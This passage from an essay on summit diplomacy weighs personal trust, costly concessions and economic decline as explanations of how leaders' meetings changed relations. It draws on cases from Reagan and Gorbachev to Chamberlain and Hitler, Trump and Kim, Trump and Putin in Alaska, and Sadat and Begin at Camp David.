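Wheeler and Holmes give the meetings a central role. Kydd credits substantial Soviet concessions, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (the INF Treaty) with its inspections, the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and the cut of 500,000 troops that Gorbachev announced in December 1988. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth point mainly to Soviet economic decline, which made the rivalry too expensive for Moscow to continue.

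All three could be partly right. A shortage of money might explain why Gorbachev made concessions, while something else explains why Americans believed he meant them. But they lead to different expectations about timing:

| Explanation | When the change should come | Whose minds should change |
|---|---|---|
| Personal trust | During or soon after good meetings, before the largest concessions | Mainly the people who met |
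| Costly acts | After the treaty, the withdrawal and the troop cuts | Anyone who could see the acts, including sceptics |
| Economic decline | When Soviet money runs short, however well the leaders get on | Soviet leaders first, with American opinions mattering less |

### What had changed before they met

Reagan began to take Soviet fears seriously about two years before he met Gorbachev. In November 1983 the KGB warned the Kremlin that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, might be the build-up to a surprise attack. Hunt and Reynolds write in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988* that the Soviet reaction shocked Reagan. In January 1984 he gave one of his most conciliatory speeches, in which he imagined an American couple and a Russian couple meeting and discovering how much they had in common. Reagan seems to have started developing security dilemma sensibility without the help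 of a summit.

Gorbachev's programme also predated his relationship with Reagan. In 1982, Chernyaev had already sketched a policy of leaving Afghanistan, staying out of Eastern Europe's affairs, removing missiles from Europe and cutting the army. On 14 March 1985, three days after becoming Soviet leader, Gorbachev told the Afghan leader, Babrak Karmal, that Soviet troops could not stay in Afghanistan "forever", according to the National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005).

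Economic decline explains this early timing best. The armed forces were taking 20 or 30 per cent of Soviet output, and Gorbachev wanted the money for reform at home. But his elderly predecessors had run much the same economy without drawing the same conclusion, so it also mattered who was in charge.

### Geneva, November 1985

Neither side expected much from the first summit. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the American arms control agency, warned that past summits had "clearly not helped moderate Soviet behavior". The Soviets became suspicious when the Americans produced no draft of a joint statement.

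Reagan and Gorbachev argued mainly over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a space-based shield against nuclear missiles. Reagan thought a shield could not threaten anyone. Gorbachev argued that a country with a shield could strike first and survive the retaliation. They repeated these positions in the formal sessions until Gorbachev burst out, "Do you take us for idiots?" Simultaneous interpretation let each leader match the other's words to his expressions and gestures, but it also made it easier for Gorbachev to interrupt.

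The private talks went better. Beside a fire in a pool house on Lake Geneva, Gorbachev told Reagan that he could understand, on a human level, how the idea of strategic defence had captured Reagan's imagination. They agreed to hold further summits in Washington and Moscow and backed the idea of halving strategic weapons. Their joint statement declared that "nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

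According to the National Security Archive's editors, Gorbachev learned that the Strategic Defense Initiative came from Reagan's own horror of nuclear war and probably not from the arms industry, and Reagan learned that Gorbachev's fear of the program was genuine.

Two of Reagan's letters help to show what the Geneva meeting added. In April 1985 he wrote that he was struck by Gorbachev's description of SDI as a means of attacking the Soviet Union. After the meeting he wrote that he had been struck by Gorbachev's "conviction" on the same point. Reagan had known the argument for seven months, so the conversation seems mostly to have persuaded him that Gorbachev believed it. This is some of the best evidence in the case that a meeting can reveal sincerity. It also fits Holmes's limits on his theory, since Reagan was judging one specific belief that Gorbachev held at the time.

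Knowing that the other man was sincere did not settle the dispute, though. Reagan kept SDI and Gorbachev kept opposing it.

It is harder to say how much trust Reagan and Gorbachev felt. Gorbachev later remembered a "spark of electric mutual trust". At the time he complained about Reagan's banalities and told party officials that the president was "maneuvering", though he may have been protecting himself from critics at home. Reagan told his chief of staff, "You could almost get to like the guy". Chernyaev's diary entry from a few days later is more useful, because he had no need to impress anyone. He wrote that the military balance had not changed, but that the leaders had come to understand that nobody would start a nuclear war.

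### Reykjavik, October 1986

The goodwill faded quickly. In January 1986 Gorbachev published a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000, after giving Reagan one day's notice. Reagan called it "hell of a propaganda move" and stopped writing his letters to Gorbachev by hand. Still, when the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and other hawks dismissed the plan as a publicity stunt, Reagan overruled them and asked for a reply that supported its goals.

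Gorbachev had growing reasons to hurry. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April gave him a glimpse of what a nuclear war might do to Europe. He also warned his advisers that without compromise the Soviet Union would be drawn into an arms race it would lose, because "we are presently at the limit of our capabilities". In September he asked Reagan for a quick meeting in Iceland or London.

The Geneva summit had evidently not taught Reagan's staff to predict Gorbachev, and they misjudged what he wanted. On 4 October, a White House expert on the Soviet Union predicted that Gorbachev would be coy and that Reagan would have to "smoke him out". The same day, Gorbachev told his own team that his ultimate goal was to eliminate nuclear weapons, according to *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006).

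At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered to halve strategic weapons and remove all Soviet and American intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted the Americans to keep SDI research inside laboratories for ten years. The two leaders agreed on zero intermediate-range missiles in Europe and 100 each elsewhere, then began discussing the abolition of far larger categories of weapons. The records are unclear on whether they meant ballistic missiles, strategic weapons or all nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed because the leaders couldn't agree on restricting SDI research to laboratories.

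Reagan had offered to share SDI once it worked. Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share milking machines. In the overnight talks between officials, a Soviet delegate, Georgy Arbatov, said the American position required "an exceptional level of trust" and that his side could not accept it. Gorbachev refused to rely on a promise that a future president might break, and Reagan refused to give up his insurance against Soviet cheating. This suggests that both leaders were still calculating the risk of betrayal.

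The 1986 Reykjavik summit ended without an agreement but moved the negotiations a long way. Savranskaya and Blanton find the American and Soviet transcripts remarkably similar, except that only the Soviet one has Reagan telling Gorbachev at the end that Gorbachev hadn't wanted an agreement. On the flight home, Gorbachev said he was "even more of an optimist". Two days later he told the Politburo that Reagan had a "caveman outlook", but he also called the summit a breakthrough.

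On 30 October the Politburo decided that it could accept SDI tests anywhere except in space, which was close to what Reagan had wanted, but it chose to keep this secret until the Americans explained what they meant by a laboratory. Weinberger had meanwhile persuaded Reagan to allow no new limits on SDI, so the secretary of state, George Shultz, could not discuss the question, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, never revealed the concession. Whatever warmth existed between the leaders, neither government was willing to reveal its position first.

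### Washington, December 1987

Gorbachev had insisted at Reykjavik that his proposals were a single package, so there could be no deal on missiles in Europe without limits on SDI. He dropped this condition in February 1987, four months after he had last seen Reagan. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had argued that the package tied Soviet hands. The timing was also good, because the Democrats' victory in the congressional elections and the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan at home.

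Gorbachev's decision to separate the terms on intermediate-range missiles from the rest of the package made the INF Treaty possible, and personal trust explains little of that decision. He told colleagues that doing business with the United States was difficult but that "we are doomed to it". Countering SDI even in a limited way would have cost his government $30–40 billion, on top of the $4 billion a year it was spending in Afghanistan. However, the terms themselves came from the Reykjavik meeting.

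Much of the remaining work was also done face to face, though not between the two leaders. Shultz went to Moscow in April, where Gorbachev agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles worldwide. Gorbachev then offered to abolish the Soviet Union's shorter-range missiles in Europe too. The United States had no missiles of that type, but Shultz's instructions required him to argue for its right to build some. Gorbachev replied, "But we want to eliminate these missiles."

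In September, Shevardnadze told Shultz in confidence that the Soviet Union would leave Afghanistan, perhaps within a year. Because the assurance was private, he would have risked little by lying, but he was telling the truth.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It abolished both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between about 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These made up only about five per cent of their nuclear weapons, but the superpowers had never before agreed to eliminate an entire category. The Soviet Union gave up far more missiles than the United States. Hunt and Reynolds judge that the summit was largely symbolic, because the hard bargaining was already over.

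By May 1987, after two summits with Gorbachev, Reagan's opinion of the Soviet system had changed less than the friendly photographs suggest. That month he assured the conservative writer William Buckley that he still believed he was dealing with an "evil empire". Buckley was an old friend and a fierce anti-communist, so Reagan may have been saying what Buckley wanted to hear. Even so, the remark is hard to reconcile with any account in which the bond formed at Geneva had already transformed how Reagan saw his rival.

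### "Trust, but verify"

Reagan first used the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" with Gorbachev at Reykjavik, and then repeated it constantly. The INF Treaty made verification routine. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors visited the sites to check the list, watched the other side destroy the missiles, and could return at short notice to look for hidden ones. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants.

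Verification makes cooperation possible with less trust. Take the earlier concession that could gain 4 or lose 36, which needs 90 per cent confidence. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a cheat early enough to limit the loss to 2. The expected loss from an untrustworthy rival is then

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 36 = 5.4

and the trust threshold falls to 5.4 / (4 + 5.4), or about 57 per cent. A leader who is only 60 per cent confident can now go ahead.

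Agreeing to inspections is also a credible sign that a government intends to comply, since inspections mainly hurt one that plans to cheat. In December 1985, Gorbachev offered to let American observers visit suspicious nuclear test sites. In the INF talks, he proposed more thorough inspections than the Americans were willing to accept in return. This was a considerable change for a state as secretive as the Soviet Union, and analysts could see it without meeting him.

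All this is hard to reconcile with the idea of bonded trust. Wheeler could reasonably say that inspections guard against disobedient officials and future leaders, who are not part of the friendship, but in that case the treaty is poor evidence that Reagan had stopped calculating the risk of trusting Gorbachev. Inspections also cannot reveal a country's future intentions. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and in 2019 the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

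### Moscow, May 1988

Reagan's advisers planned the Moscow summit so that little could happen there. They wanted to consolidate what they had, and White House staff drew up a list of "possible tricks for deflecting the momentum of conversation". They feared that the two leaders would again go further than their officials, as they had at Reykjavik, which suggests how much a meeting could change.

The leaders exchanged the documents that brought the INF Treaty into force, but they could not finish START, the larger treaty on strategic weapons, partly because the US Navy would not give up its sea-launched cruise missiles. People mostly remember Reagan's remark in Red Square. It was less spontaneous than it looked, since Gorbachev had urged him through a private channel in March to say something similar. Reagan could still have refused, and making the remark lost him some support in his own party.

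If Reagan's letter to Buckley was honest, he changed his mind about the "evil empire" between May 1987 and May 1988. During that year, the Soviet Union accepted the INF Treaty with its inspections and began to pull its troops out of Afghanistan, and Gorbachev pushed further political reforms. The two leaders met only once that year before the Moscow summit, to sign the treaty. This timing fits Kydd's explanation better than one based on instant rapport, but because they signed the treaty at a summit, nobody can fully separate the treaty's effect from the meeting's.

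### Reagan, Shultz and Weinberger

American officials saw the Soviets make the same sacrifices but drew different conclusions, so those sacrifices were not enough on their own to create trust. Shultz came to think Gorbachev was serious, and Reagan followed more slowly. Weinberger never trusted Gorbachev or believed in his reforms. When the Soviets made concessions, Weinberger wanted to increase the pressure and take more without giving anything back. In 1987 he advised Reagan to hold "no negotiations for two years".

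Yarhi-Milo tested her idea of selective attention on the Reagan administration, among other cases, and developed the argument in her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014). On this view, Reagan and Shultz gave weight to their personal dealings with the Soviets, while Weinberger fitted Soviet behaviour to what he already believed. Across all the cases, she drew on some 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and found strong support for her idea but only mixed support for the rival theories.

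Reagan and Shultz, the two men who changed their minds, were the two who kept meeting Gorbachev, but the meetings may not fully explain the change, because officials who were open to persuasion were more likely to be in the room. Reagan had said in 1982 that he would rather "sit around a table and tell the Russians quietly" than issue ultimatums, and Shultz had favoured dialogue before Gorbachev took office. Shultz kept Weinberger off the plane to Geneva because he expected him to obstruct the talks. Attending a summit also didn't persuade everyone. The Pentagon official Richard Perle and the national security adviser, John Poindexter, were both at Reykjavik and would not compromise on SDI.

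Weinberger's view had some logic too. If a hostile Soviet leader who was running out of money would have made the same concessions as a peaceful one, the concessions revealed little about which kind of leader Gorbachev was. Because the Soviet economy was declining, this is a real problem for Kydd's explanation. The objection is weaker for the inspections and political reforms, which saved little money and would have been awkward for a leader who planned to cheat.

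### Bush's pause

George H. W. Bush provides a second test. When he became president in January 1989, the INF Treaty was in force, the last Soviet troops were about to leave Afghanistan, and Gorbachev had just announced his troop cuts at the United Nations. Bush had been Reagan's vice-president for eight years and had met Gorbachev himself. Yet he suspended most diplomacy with Moscow for a policy review that became known as the "pause".

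Savranskaya and Blanton (2009), in *Bush and Gorbachev at Malta*, describe the change from Reagan to Bush as a move from doves to hawks who did not believe Gorbachev was a true reformer. The costly-acts explanation does not easily account for this disbelief, since the acts were already public. The change also shows that Bush did not inherit Reagan's trust in Gorbachev. Meeting Gorbachev had not been enough to give Bush the same trust, although he later recalled their earlier talks as comfortable.

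Bush may have had reasons besides distrust for the pause. Savranskaya and Blanton think he was anxious that Gorbachev was more popular around the world and kept taking the initiative. A government facing a weakening rival can also wait without much risk, as Britain could after the Napoleonic Wars. Bush might have thought Gorbachev was probably sincere and still seen no reason to hurry.

Bush's trip to Eastern Europe in July 1989 ended the pause. Reform-minded communist leaders in Poland and Hungary pleaded with him to reach out to Gorbachev, because this would give them room for their own reforms. Bush also saw how fast events were moving and worried that they could destabilize the region. On the flight home, he wrote to Gorbachev to propose a meeting. He did so because he feared what might happen without one, not because he had gained confidence in Gorbachev. At Malta, he said he had changed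 "180 degrees" on whether a meeting was needed.

### Malta, December 1989

The Berlin Wall had already fallen when Bush and Gorbachev met on a Soviet cruise ship. Bush's advisers had told him to avoid negotiating on arms control and to appear to be leading as much as Gorbachev was. Two days after the summit ended, his adviser Condoleezza Rice wrote that Bush had committed himself to "an ambitious arms control agenda". Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that Bush realized from talking to Gorbachev how much Gorbachev was offering.

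In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *US Memorandums of Conversation, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev* (1989), Bush opened the first session with a long list of proposals, before Gorbachev had said anything of substance. Bush wanted to settle the main disputes over START by the following summer and sign a treaty on conventional forces. If Gorbachev accepted his plan for chemical weapons, the United States would stop modernizing its own once a global ban took effect. Gorbachev remarked that the administration had "already decided what to do". The conversation therefore can't have produced those proposals, though the approaching date of the summit may have forced Bush's officials to agree on them.

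Gorbachev corrected one important mistake at the summit. Bush had assumed that Gorbachev would press for American troops to leave Europe, but Gorbachev told him that he wanted the United States to stay. Gorbachev had already said so publicly several times, and State Department intelligence had predicted in a memo three days before the summit that he would take this position. The information was already available in Washington, but Bush seems to have needed to hear it from Gorbachev to believe it.

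Gorbachev also promised that the Soviet Union would "under no circumstances start a war" and said it was ready to stop regarding the United States as an adversary. On their own, these assurances proved little, because a leader planning an attack could have said the same. But he also said that his army was cutting its bridging and landing equipment and replacing strike aircraft with defensive ones, which American intelligence could check. These changes were much like those of the hypothetical government that scraps the equipment it would need for an invasion.

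Bush even changed some of his wording. Gorbachev objected when the Americans spoke of ending Europe's division on the basis of "Western values", which sounded to him like a claim of victory. Immediately after the summit, Bush spoke in Brussels of values that were becoming "universal ideals".

The new agenda brought results slowly. START was not ready until July 1991, because the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, and the Navy resisted on-site inspections and limits on cruise missiles. At Malta, Gorbachev proposed removing tactical nuclear weapons from both navies, but Bush did not withdraw America's from surface ships until September 1991. Savranskaya and Blanton think the pause delayed disarmament by at least two years, by which time Gorbachev no longer had the power at home to carry out his side of an agreement. They may be right, but Soviet generals might also have resisted a faster agreement.

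### German unification and the Baltic republics

Holmes uses German unification as an example of a leader's private position becoming apparent in person. Gorbachev publicly resisted the idea of a united Germany in NATO. At Malta he insisted that there were two German states and complained that West German chancellor Helmut Kohl was "in too much of a hurry". But he also called it premature to say whether a united Germany would be in NATO, and said more than once that history should decide. Bush replied that he would do nothing reckless to speed up unification, but that he could not be asked to disapprove of it.

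A hopeful listener could have concluded that Gorbachev would not use force to keep Germany divided. He had also told Bush that every country had the right to choose its own path and later change it. In Washington on 31 May 1990, Bush asked whether this right allowed a united Germany to choose its own alliance. Gorbachev agreed that it did, which dismayed some of his aides, and he settled the matter with Kohl in July.

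That sequence fits Holmes's argument, but "let history decide" could just as easily have been a way to delay, and people read it differently once they know the outcome. Gorbachev also had fewer options as the East German state collapsed, and he badly needed West German loans. Economic decline explains much of why he gave way, but the meetings may help explain why he did so calmly and why Bush thought it was safe to ask.

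The talks on Germany also show that a spoken assurance may count for little later. In February 1990 the US secretary of state, James Baker, suggested to Gorbachev that NATO would not move "one inch" eastward if a united Germany stayed in the alliance. The final treaty contained no such general promise, and Russian and Western officials have argued ever since about what was agreed. Even if Baker was sincere, he could not bind later American governments.

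Bush's confidence in Gorbachev faced a more severe test in the Baltic republics of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which wanted to leave the Soviet Union. Bush warned at Malta that using force against them would create a "firestorm". Gorbachev answered that he was committed to a democratic process but that separatism would endanger his reforms. After Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, Moscow cut off much of its fuel, and Bush began to doubt that Gorbachev would avoid violence.

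These doubts were sensible. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed unarmed civilians in Vilnius, Lithuania. Historians still argue about how much Gorbachev knew beforehand, so his intentions at Malta may have been sincere. Bush had reconsidered as evidence came in, despite his friendly feelings, and on this question calculating served him better than suspending judgment would have.

### How much can the meetings explain?

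The meetings explain little of why Soviet policy changed. Gorbachev wanted to leave Afghanistan before he met Reagan, and he gave up the Reykjavik package for political and financial reasons. Even if the American president had refused every summit, Gorbachev would probably still have needed to spend less on weapons.

But a Soviet offer was useful only if the Americans took it seriously, and they usually underestimated Gorbachev, as they did before Reykjavik and again before Malta. In 1987, too, he was ready to go further on arms cuts and regional conflicts than the Americans expected or could match, according to History News Network's *Records show Gorbachev was willing to go much further than the Americans*. Reagan accepted offers that Weinberger wanted to refuse, which economic decline cannot explain. He did so partly because he hated nuclear weapons and partly because of what he learned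 about Gorbachev in person.

The Soviet side also learned from the meetings. *The last superpower summits* (2016), Savranskaya and Blanton's collection of the transcripts, credits Geneva and Reykjavik with reducing Moscow's sense of threat. Chernyaev's diary supports this for Geneva. A Soviet leader who still feared an American attack would have found it much harder to defend deep cuts in front of his generals, however short of money he was.

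Janice Gross Stein argues in Jervis and colleagues that enemies usually make peace through several routes at once, and that seems right here. The meetings probably made agreement come sooner, perhaps by years for the INF Treaty, and go further. There is much weaker evidence that the leaders stopped calculating risks and interests. Reagan demanded inspections to the end, Gorbachev never accepted Reagan's assurances about SDI, and Bush kept watching the Baltic republics.

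## What do other summits show?

Reagan and Gorbachev met, grew to trust each other and signed an agreement, so it is hard to say how much each of these contributed to the others. Other summits help because the three did not always occur together. Some leaders have trusted a man who was deceiving them, or liked each other without agreeing on anything. Egypt and Israel made a lasting peace although their leaders could hardly stand each other.

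### Chamberlain and Hitler, 1938

In September 1938, Hitler was threatening to invade Czechoslovakia over the Sudetenland, a border region with about three million German speakers. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had never met him. Chamberlain flew to Germany three times in two weeks, and at the last meeting, in Munich, Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Germany take the region.

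Four days after the first meeting, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he thought he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face, but that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". At the second meeting, in Bad Godesberg, Hitler rejected terms he had seemed ready to accept and demanded an almost immediate handover of the territory. Chamberlain still assured his cabinet that Hitler would not deliberately deceive a man he respected.

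He was badly wrong. In May, Hitler had signed a directive stating his decision to smash Czechoslovakia by military action. Three weeks after Munich, he ordered his forces to prepare to take the rest of the country, and in March 1939 they occupied Prague.

Holmes argues that Munich does not refute his theory, because Chamberlain overruled a correct intuition. Chamberlain's letter gives this some support, since he did notice Hitler's ruthlessness. But at the same meeting he also got the impression that Hitler would keep his word, and he had no way of telling which impression to believe. Holmes also can't set the case aside by saying that meetings reveal only specific, present intentions, because Hitler's plan to destroy Czechoslovakia was such an intention.

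Some of Chamberlain's colleagues who did not go to Godesberg judged Hitler better than he did. Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, was appalled when he read Hitler's new terms, and he argued with the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, who had been willing to accept them. After a bad night's sleep, Halifax told the cabinet that Hitler had given nothing and was dictating terms as though he had won a war. This is only one case, though, and Chamberlain had staked more on success than his colleagues had.

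It is less clear how much Chamberlain's trust changed British policy. He planned his first flight before he had any impression of Hitler, and his military chiefs had advised that Britain could not save Czechoslovakia. He would probably have looked for a deal even if he had disliked Hitler. He also kept rearming Britain after Munich, so he had not stopped weighing the risks altogether. His trust does help explain why he expected the deal to last.

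### Bush and Putin, 2001

President George W. Bush first met Vladimir Putin in Slovenia in June 2001. When a reporter asked whether Americans could trust Putin, Bush replied that he had looked him in the eye, found him "very straightforward and trustworthy" and got "a sense of his soul". The two had talked about a cross that Putin's mother had given him, which survived a fire at his country house. Bush was a devout Christian and Putin a former KGB officer, so many people later concluded that Putin had manipulated Bush.

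Relations went fairly well for the next few years. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Putin accepted American bases in Central Asia, and in 2002 the two presidents signed a treaty to cut their deployed nuclear warheads. Russia then invaded Georgia in 2008, seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin may have had no such plans in 2001, in which case Bush could not have seen them. Bush's impression was a reasonable judgment of what Putin would do over the next two years, but people remember it as a blunder because they compare it with what Putin did over two decades.

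Bush's trust also gained Putin very little. Within six months Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Putin wanted to keep, and in 2004 NATO admitted the three Baltic republics. Unlike Chamberlain, who gave up part of Czechoslovakia, Bush seems to have conceded nothing because of his trust.

Robert Gates, who later served as Bush's defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that he too had looked into Putin's eyes and, just as he expected, had seen a killer. Bush had hoped to find a partner and thought he had found one. The comparison isn't fair, because relations had soured by the time Gates met Putin and Gates wrote with hindsight, but it suggests that leaders often see in a rival's face what they already believed.

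Friendly relations can also result from policy. In a survey of past summits published by KCUR (2018), Angela Stent, who led Russian studies at Georgetown University, thought the warmth between the U.S. and Russian presidents of the 1990s reflected a Russian leadership that was then pro-Western and wanted to move closer to the United States. That warmth had largely gone by the end of Boris Yeltsin's presidency.

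### Kennedy and Khrushchev at Vienna, 1961

A meeting can make a leader look weak as well as sincere or insincere. Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, less than two months after his failed attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro by landing Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Khrushchev lectured him about communism and threatened to sign a peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year, which he said would end the Western powers' rights in Berlin. Right afterwards, Kennedy told the journalist James Reston that the meeting had been the roughest thing in his life. He thought the Bay of Pigs had convinced Khrushchev that he was inexperienced and had no guts.

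Khrushchev's view of Kennedy is harder to establish. In some accounts, he told aides that Kennedy was too young and too weak, but he praised Kennedy as a statesman in his memoirs.

The following months were dangerous. In July Kennedy asked Congress for another $3.25 billion in military spending and said he would call up reservists. In August the East German government began building the Berlin Wall. In October American and Soviet tanks faced each other across the border in Berlin, and a year later the Soviet Union had missiles in Cuba.

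The Vienna summit did not create the Berlin crisis, though Druckman and Wallensteen note in *Summit Meetings* that people often describe the meeting as a turning point for the worse, just as they describe Geneva in 1985 as one for the better. Khrushchev had first issued an ultimatum over Berlin in 1958, and a week before Vienna he told the Soviet leadership that he meant to force the issue. The growing number of East Germans fleeing through Berlin also gave him a reason to act, whoever was president.

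The Vienna summit probably made the Berlin crisis worse, partly because Kennedy came home believing he had to prove he was tough. If Khrushchev left with the mistaken impression that Kennedy would give way, the US military build-up gave him good reason to drop it, and he withdrew his deadline in October. The two leaders did agree on one thing in Vienna, to support a neutral Laos, and their governments signed an international agreement on it the next year.

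Most theory about face-to-face diplomacy concerns whether a leader can detect peaceful intentions. In a dispute like Berlin, each leader also wants to know how much the other is willing to risk. A frank and conciliatory manner could reassure a fearful rival but encourage one looking for an opportunity.

### Trump and Kim, 2018 to 2026

The meeting between President Trump and Kim Jong-un in Singapore on 12 June 2018 was the first summit between a sitting American president and a North Korean leader. Janice Gross Stein points out in Jervis and colleagues that the two leaders skipped the usual preparation and relied on meeting in person to break the deadlock. Their summit is therefore an unusually direct test of what personal chemistry can do.

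Trump spoke of a "very special bond" with Kim, and South Korean officials reported that Kim had "unwavering trust" in Trump, though either man could have been faking the bond. Their joint statement offered North Korea security guarantees and committed it to work towards denuclearization, but did not define denuclearization or say when it would happen.

The second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, was supposed to fill in the details. Kim offered to dismantle his main nuclear complex, at Yongbyon, if the United States lifted most of the sanctions imposed since 2016. Trump wanted more and left without a deal. In April Kim accused the Americans of bad faith, and in May he resumed testing short-range missiles. Trump responded on Twitter that Kim "does not want to break his promise to me". When asked whether the tests were a breach of trust, he said they were not.

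Trump interpreted a bad sign generously, as Wheeler's theory would predict of a leader who had bonded with a rival. Doing so is dangerous because, as Wheeler points out, even short-range tests give North Korean scientists useful data for building missiles that can reach the United States.

Trump and Kim met for a third time that June, at the border between the two Koreas. In 2022, North Korea resumed testing intercontinental missiles and passed a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible. CBS News' *Trump says he expects to meet again with North Korea's Kim*, from August 2026, describes Trump as having nothing to show for the three summits. Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, said that month that the leaders' relationship "remains excellent" but called American policies hostile, according to *Trump teases potential Kim Jong Un meeting later this year* (Mack, 2026).

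Trump talked of seeing Kim again during his trip to China in November 2026 but did not. Cole (2026), in *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening*, reports that the United States still offered no concessions without full denuclearization. Edward Howell, who has written a book on North Korea and its partners, told Cole that Kim would talk only if Washington accepted North Korea as a nuclear state. These positions are about as far apart as they were in Hanoi. Eight years of declared friendship have not narrowed the gap, probably because it comes from Kim's wish to keep his weapons and not from a misunderstanding.

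The best argument for the meetings is that they reduced the risk of war. In 2017 Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", and Kim was testing missiles that could reach American cities. Wheeler suggests that Kim's restraint in testing after Singapore might show that he understood American fears. But Kim had announced his pause in nuclear and long-range tests in April 2018, two months before he met Trump, so the meeting itself can't have caused the pause, though the prospect of it might have.

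Photographs of the Singapore summit may have mattered more than the leaders' conversation. Plithides (2021), in *Why Summit Optics May Help De-escalate Public Appetite for Conflict*, found that photographs of the two leaders together made Americans less belligerent towards North Korea, even though the summit did not improve Trump's approval rating. Leaders could reduce public belligerence this way without learning anything about each other.

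### Trump and Putin in Alaska, 2025

Trump met Putin in Anchorage on 15 August 2025 to discuss the war in Ukraine, having invited him about a week earlier. Before the meeting, Trump demanded a ceasefire and threatened severe consequences if Putin refused. He greeted Putin on a red carpet, gave him a lift in the presidential limousine and talked with him for nearly three hours. Putin did not agree to a ceasefire, but Trump rated the meeting ten out of ten. The next day Trump dropped his demand and said Russia and Ukraine should go straight to a full peace agreement, as Putin preferred.

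Three days after the summit, an open microphone caught Trump quietly telling the French president, Emmanuel Macron, that he thought Putin "wants to make a deal for me". This private remark is good evidence of what Trump believed. He moved towards Putin's position within a day of meeting him, much as he had moved towards his rival's position in Singapore by suspending military exercises. This suggests that a meeting can change policy very quickly.

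The change did not bring peace. A year later, The Straits Times' *One year after Putin-Trump summit, ‘spirit of Anchorage’ dissipated* (2026) reported that American mediation had stalled and that both armies were stepping up their attacks. Russia wanted recognition of its territorial claims and relief from sanctions, while Ukraine refused to give up land. Ukraine did not take part in the Anchorage summit, so even complete trust between Trump and Putin could not have settled the war without Ukraine's consent.

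Russian officials have since described the Anchorage summit differently. In June 2026 Putin said that the leaders had reached no agreements and only discussed possibilities, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *No Agreements Reached in Anchorage, But 'Possibilities' Discussed* (2026). In September Kommersant's *Лавров* (2026) reported that his foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Putin had accepted Trump's proposal on Ukraine without changes. Both could be true, since a leader can accept a proposal without signing anything, but outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether either side has broken its word. Trump and Putin met again in November 2026, at a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

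### Sadat and Begin

Egypt and Israel had fought four wars by November 1977, when Anwar Sadat announced that he was willing to go to Jerusalem. The Israeli army's chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, warned publicly that the offer might be cover for another surprise attack like Egypt's in 1973. Sadat arrived ten days after his announcement. His speech to the Israeli parliament, in front of cameras from around the world, in effect recognized Israel and infuriated other Arab governments.

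Stein argues that the visit jolted most of Israel's senior leaders out of assumptions that decades of conflict had reinforced, and thinks they then read Sadat correctly. For the first time they seriously considered returning the Sinai peninsula in exchange for recognition and a permanent peace. Wheeler thinks Begin misread Sadat, and uses the case to argue that even a dramatic costly signal fails without bonded trust.

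Stein and Wheeler could both be right, because Stein is writing about most of the leadership and Wheeler about one man. The defence minister, Ezer Weizman, got on well with Sadat and became one of the strongest Israeli advocates of a deal. But if Begin did misread Sadat, the case is a bigger problem for Wheeler than he allows, because Israel would have made peace under a prime minister who neither trusted nor understood his counterpart. Wheeler's claim about how leaders come to read signals would still stand, but it would matter less to anyone whose aim is peace.

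In September 1977 the Israeli foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, had also secretly met an Egyptian deputy prime minister, Hassan Tuhami, in Morocco to explore what each side might accept. Sadat therefore had some idea of what he might gain before he took the risk.

The two leaders made little progress on their own, and failed to agree when they met again in Egypt that December. In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter brought them to Camp David, his country retreat, for 13 days. According to Druckman and Wallensteen, direct talks there only strengthened the leaders' dislike of each other, which pushed Carter to deal with them one at a time. For most of the summit he and his staff carried successive drafts between the cabins.

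The result was a framework for returning all of the Sinai to Egypt, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in March 1979. The treaty limited the forces Egypt could station in the Sinai, provided for outside monitors and spread the Israeli withdrawal over three years. Each side could see what the other did before taking the next step, so the treaty did not depend on the leaders trusting each other. The United States also promised both countries large amounts of aid. Egyptian soldiers assassinated Sadat in October 1981, but Israel still completed the withdrawal the following April.

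Other explanations of Camp David don't involve trust. Eagle, in *“Optimal” Behavior in International Negotiation*, notes that many people credit Begin's hard bargaining. Begin was willing to leave without an agreement and Sadat badly needed one, which helps explain why the accords were much firmer on the Sinai than on the Palestinians.

### Camp David in 1978 and 2000

In *The psychological logic of peace summits*, Marcus Holmes and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2017) compare two summits at Camp David, and they think empathy helps to explain why the first succeeded. The second was in July 2000, when President Bill Clinton invited the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Barak, and the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, there for two weeks. They left without an agreement, and a Palestinian uprising began that September.

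Empathy here means the ability to see things from another person's point of view and understand what that person thinks and feels. It doesn't require sympathy. A leader who conveys empathy, through words, expressions or manner, helps the other side judge whether he is negotiating in good faith and what a deal might look like. If the leaders can't do this themselves, a skilled mediator can do some of it for them.

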